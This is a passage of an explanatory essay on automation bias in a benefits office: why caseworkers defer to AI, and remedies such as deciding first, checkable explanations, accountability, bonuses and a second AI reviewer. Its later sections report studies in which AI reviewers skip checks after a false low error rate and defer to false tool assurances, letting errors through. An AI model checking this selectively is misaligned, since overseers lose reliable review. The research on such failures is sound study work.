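Jovchevski and colleagues think deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at something people can't check, or could check only very slowly. But it is hard to tell rational deference from bias without hindsight. They count it as strong bias when Rosbach's pathologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but not when the AI corrected them. Yet the same habit of giving weight to the AI produced both results, and the pathologists' average error fell. A sensible policy of deferring will produce some mistakes that look like bias afterwards.

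Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. He thinks an applicant with an unusual but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI rates her high-risk. He knows its data included few gig workers, but he follows it because it is usually accurate. Its general accuracy doesn't remove his specific reason to doubt it in this case. A caseworker who knows the AI handles irregular pay poorly is in the same position when he sees the bonus.

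### Calculators and lifts

People accept a calculator's answer and step into a lift without checking either, and few would call that a bias. Passengers can reasonably use a lift without checking it because somebody else does. British law requires a competent person to examine a workplace passenger lift thoroughly at least every six months. Many lift failures, such as stopping between floors, are also immediately obvious to the people inside, whereas a refusal letter looks the same whether the decision was right or wrong.

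Arithmetic also has the advantage that everyone agrees on the right answer. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium chip made small errors in certain divisions. Most users would never have noticed. But once he reported the errors publicly, anyone with the chip could repeat one of the divisions and see that the result was wrong. Intel offered replacements before the end of the year, at a cost of $475 million. One outsider's complaint was enough, because nobody could dispute the right answer and he didn't need Intel's records to prove the error.

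Horizon also did sums, but the sub-postmasters couldn't redo them without their opponents' records. In Robodebt, the sums were correct, but the agency misinterpreted the result.

A benefits AI might deserve the trust people give a calculator for some parts of its job but not for others. If it lists the figures it took from each payslip, the claimant can check them, and an independent tester can run thousands of examples through it. But it may also have to decide whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment. Two careful officials might disagree about that, and then there is no agreed answer to test the AI against.

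### An accurate decision that nobody answers for

Accuracy can only be measured against a particular aim. Angelova and colleagues could score bail judges because the law gave the judges a single aim, to release most defendants while keeping missed hearings and new arrests to a minimum. They note that this wouldn't work for sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. Someone has to decide how much each aim matters, and even perfect predictions of reoffending would not determine that.

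Even where the right answer is clear, the state may owe the person concerned more than that answer. Imagine an AI that decides 99.9% of claims correctly but gives no reasons, in an office where nobody can explain its decisions. A woman whose claim it refuses can't tell whether its decision was a mistake. Reasons would help her find one, but she is entitled to them even if the decision was right, because the state is using its power over her and somebody should be able to account for that.

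If caseworkers are wrong on 5% of claims and the AI on 1%, having caseworkers decide all 100,000 claims a year without the AI means 4,000 more wrong decisions. Someone who can't pay her rent may well prefer a prompt, correct payment to a wrong refusal from an official who considered her claim carefully.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies debated a much larger version of this choice, after what Axios described as a belief among some Anthropic employees that people should often let superintelligent AI make decisions. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to give up control and, according to Newsweek, distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. A benefits decision resembles both, since it applies a rule to some payslips and exercises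 public power over a person.

The office can be answerable without having an official decide every claim. It could let the AI decide the straightforward ones, have it list the income it counted, and give a named official the duty to defend or change the decision if the claimant asks. That official would need the time and authority to look at the case afresh. The woman with the bonus would then have reasons for the decision and a person to argue with. This would help much less if a claimant was too ill or discouraged to ask, so the office would still have to look for the AI's mistakes itself.

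## What gets people checking again

The benefits office may still want people to decide some claims, such as those with irregular pay. For these it needs caseworkers to look for the AI's mistakes, but they are used to clicking "confirm". The office could change what they see on screen, what it pays them for or how it divides up the work. It could also have a second AI do the checking.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

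The caseworker who confirmed the refusal saw the system's recommendation to refuse before he saw the payslip. The office could hide the recommendation until he has entered his own decision. If the two disagree, he at least has to notice it.

The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), which compared it with two milder designs, in which people had to click a button or wait 30 seconds before the AI's suggestion appeared. All three are cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for anything that interrupts a quick judgement and makes people think. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals.

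| | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI's answer and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with a forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions helped people resist the AI's wrong suggestions, though people who had no AI still did much better on the meals where it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that people with a forcing function were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for other people using the AI, which cancelled most of their gain on the meals where it was wrong. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 75% overall. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait.

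People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted their version of the system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office that let its staff vote on which version to use might end up with the one that lets the most errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar tension in earlier research, where the designs that most reduced over-reliance often frustrated people.

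Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points, and students' fell by 9.6, evidently because some people gave up right answers they had already recorded.

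Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders directly in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigning 70 American doctors to see a language model's opinion on difficult cases before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, and the researchers had not planted mistakes in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors catch errors. The model also received the doctor's answers along with the case and seemed to echo them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An office that wants two separate opinions therefore has to keep the person and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have given their own.

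Having caseworkers decide before they see the AI's answer also takes time. If they spent 30 minutes on every claim, the office would be back to 50,000 hours of work a year, so it could do this for only some claims.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The office could instead have the AI explain its recommendation, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

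Explanations work only some of the time. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this is because people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they gain from it. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

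In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worth a caseworker's time only if the AI's error rate was above about 5.2%. An explanation that reads "income exceeds the limit" doesn't shorten the check, because he still has to add up the payslips. If the screen instead shows the payslip with the bonus highlighted as regular pay, he might check it in 30 seconds. If he catches as many errors as before, checking is now worthwhile down to an error rate of about 0.5%. But he can check only what the AI shows him. If it missed a document, the screen won't highlight anything from it.

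Links to sources seem a good way to make checking easier, but the evidence conflicts on whether they help people judge an AI's answers. Welzel and Vincent cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong answers alike, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a more worrying pattern among 46 physicians. When they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, they adopted right advice far more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong advice far less often (35% against 92%). Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. Answers with a supporting source may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gap. But a reviewer could easily take a real source as proof that the AI had read it correctly.

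The form of an explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The steps may have helped because they give a reader separate claims to check.

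### Training, warnings and having to justify a decision

Training is the easiest remedy for offices to arrange. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop the faulty recommendations from lowering scores.

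A warning about a particular case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases, again with serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light rating each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other AI models, so the doctors had a second machine opinion as well as a reason to be careful. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also do harm by giving the reviewer another reason not to check it.

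Having to justify decisions works differently, by giving the reviewer something to lose. In a 2000 follow-up to their flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. People seem to try harder when somebody will look at their individual results, as in the shared monitoring task described earlier.

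An office can easily hold people to account for the wrong thing. A caseworker who has to explain only his overrides, or his slow days, has a reason to accept the system's recommendations. The office could instead ask him to justify a random sample of his decisions, including those where he accepted the recommendation, to a colleague who has read the file. This would take two people's time, and it might make an anxious caseworker slower without making him more accurate.

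### A bonus for thinking independently

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, propose paying people for working out the answer themselves. Their model starts with a person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is and can either accept its answer or solve the task alone. He accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the user would be right alone. λ (lambda) is the effort of solving the task himself, γ (gamma) is his gain from a right answer, and β (beta) is his loss from a wrong one. Because solving the task always takes some effort, he accepts some answers from an AI that is less accurate than he is.

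Suppose a caseworker would be right on 95% of claims with irregular pay, needs 30 minutes to decide one by hand, and would spend up to two hours to be right rather than wrong. He will accept an AI's answer if the AI is right on at least 70% of such claims (0.95 − 30/120). A bonus for each claim he decides correctly by himself can raise that threshold to his own 95%. In the model, the right bonus is λ / P_H, his time per claim divided by his accuracy, or about 32 minutes' pay. Unlike a bonus for accuracy alone, it doesn't grow as the AI improves. But the office has to know that he did the work himself.

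Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they could accept the AI's label or choose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. The second earned 3p for every right answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen the label themselves. The third earned 3p for every right answer, plus another 6p if they had chosen the label themselves when the AI was unsure.

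| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose a label themselves, but the same one as the AI | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people rely on the AI less, but it is less certain that they made people more accurate. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as highly significant, but with 60 people in each group, a gap of one percentage point (less than a tenth of a standard deviation) could easily be due to chance. Even the gain of about seven points on the pictures that suited people is uncertain.

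The bonus on every picture also led some participants to cheat. They admitted that they chose to "solve" a picture when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. The 45.4% figure probably overstates the cheating, because people who label more pictures themselves will honestly agree with the AI more often. The targeted bonus caused less cheating, but it increased mental effort and slowed people down. It also requires an AI that can predict when it is likely to be wrong.

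Paying people for accuracy may not restore their willingness to admit uncertainty. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 35% of the time, and people with it only 1% of the time. Payment for accuracy made people override the AI more, but those with AI advice still declined to answer only 7% of the time. In a benefits office, "I don't know" is often the right response to an odd payslip, because it leads staff to phone the claimant.

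### Changing the work

The remedies so far come from experiments with stored or invented cases, but breast screening offers some evidence from a working service. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which Dembrower and colleagues replaced the second of two radiologists with an AI that read each X-ray independently. This halved the radiologists' independent readings, and the service found about as many cancers as before. Cases sent to arbitration, where specialists settle disagreements, rose by 38%. The trial shows that a service can move people's attention from routine cases to disputed ones without finding fewer cancers, but it doesn't show that the remaining radiologists read more carefully.

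The benefits office could do something similar by reviewing fewer claims more thoroughly. With its 10,000 hours, it can spend six minutes on each of 100,000 claims or 30 minutes on each of 20,000. Suppose a full 30-minute decision catches 95% of the errors. If the quick checks catch 80%, the chosen 20,000 claims must contain more than 84% of all the errors for the change to catch more of them. That requires a very good way of picking risky claims. But if the office has planted errors and found that hurried caseworkers catch only 25%, the chosen claims need to contain only about 26% of all the errors, which a method slightly better than random choice could achieve. So the office should measure its current detection rate before it decides.

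The office could also make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as rejecting one. For example, whichever button caseworkers click, they could be asked which line of which document supports the decision. The case for this rests mainly on reasoning about the effort each choice takes. Adding work to every acceptance would slow the office down, and caseworkers might learn to click on the same line each time. Making rejections easier instead would take less work, but the office would lose the explanations that help it find faults.

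Regular work without the AI should help caseworkers keep their skills, but the best field evidence, from the colonoscopy studies, is only about skill. Nobody measured whether a weekly day without AI would make doctors more alert to its mistakes on the other four days. Patients or claimants might also get worse decisions on the day without it if the AI is more accurate than the staff.

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them, if reviewers quickly learn what they missed. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from overlooking rare items in pictures. Most failed, but short bursts of practice, in which the items were common and people got full feedback, helped them keep searching well when the items became rare again and the feedback stopped. Airports have long used planted images, so the method is practical in a real workplace,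 but the results described earlier don't show that it makes screeners better.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes a similar exercise in which clinicians receive deliberately wrong AI advice in simulated cases. Simulation is safer because no wrong decision can reach a patient, but clinicians know they are practising. Planting errors in the real queue avoids this problem, though staff may resent it if managers use the results to punish individuals.

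### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI doesn't get bored after 500 correct claims, and it can read every payslip. But it may still skip checks if the effort seems to outweigh the benefit.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs written by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures from company accounts, and Lijo replaced one figure with a wrong one in some briefs. The reviewer could look up the original figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

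When the reviewer had the true error rate, it followed this arithmetic closely, checking nothing in three-quarters of the briefs at 2% and every line at 10% or more. Lijo then told it that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when it had the true rate. By the values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of harm.

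The AI corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The test was small and used one model with explicit costs, but an office that copied the supplier's accuracy claim into the reviewer's instructions could get the same result. Requiring the AI to open every payslip would be safer than letting it decide which ones to check.

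AI reviewers may also defer to other software. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models search computer code for security flaws using notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some notes falsely assured the model that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others falsely warned that one was missing. Across 11 versions of models from four companies, the false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while the false warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances, because warnings prompted it to check the code more than assurances did.

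When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each note, it refuted 76% of the false assurances. They then tried to build this checking into the task. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in one sample, but the gain did not replicate in another. Having the model decide before it saw the notes, much as Buçinca's participants did, made little difference when the assurances were false. Checking each note in a separate step worked better, raising deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on new cases with false assurances, but it doubled the number of calls to the model. A second model gained 6 points, which could have been chance.

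So an office should have the second AI check specific claims, such as "this £640 is regular pay", before it sees the first AI's conclusion. Even then, the second AI can't catch a mistake it would make itself. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* similarly points out that arbitration between an AI and human readers can correct the AI's errors only if the readers don't share them.

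Suppose the benefits AI gets 1,000 of its 100,000 claims wrong, and a second AI catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. If the two share none, 100 errors get through. Now suppose half the errors come from one employer's payslips, where bonuses are labelled so badly that both AIs treat them as regular pay. The second AI misses all 500 of those and 50 of the others, so 550 get through. A third AI with the same weakness would reduce this only to 505.

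Two AIs may share a weakness because they learned from similar data, received the same instructions or are reading the same poor scan. Using models from different companies, as Qazi and colleagues did for their traffic light, should help with similar data but not with the other two causes. To find out how much weakness the AIs share, the office would have to test the second AI on real mistakes made by the first, since invented errors can't show this. People would have to find those mistakes by deciding claims again without seeing either AI's answer. A second AI can therefore reduce human checking, but the office still needs some careful human work to know whether the reduction is safe.

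### Preventing a habit and breaking one

Most of these studies test whether a measure stops people from deferring to the system while that measure is in place. Forcing designs, explanations that are easy to check, warnings about particular cases and targeted bonuses have each reduced reliance on wrong answers or improved results in at least one experiment. The participants had usually spent an hour or less with the system, whereas a caseworker who has clicked "confirm" for five years has a settled routine, a quota based on that routine, and perhaps no memory of deciding a claim alone.

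There is very little evidence on how to get people checking again once they have stopped. In Wolfe's experiments, bursts of practice reversed a tendency to miss rare items, but that tendency had developed in the laboratory. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after they saw their results, but by then they had also had more practice. Nobody had tested the Dutch civil servants before the childcare benefits scandal, so their caution afterwards may not have been new. The effect of an order to check more carefully could also wear off, as the effect of Kentucky's law on its judges did.

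The experiment missing from all the studies described here would not need to be very large. An office whose reviewers had used the same system for years could plant errors in the queues of half its teams, promptly tell those reviewers whether they had caught them, and leave the other teams as they were. To compare the two groups, it would plant errors without feedback in every team's queue before the programme, at the end and again six months later. About 60 planted errors in each group at each stage would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 25% from one of 50%, though the office would need rather more if some reviewers are much better than others.
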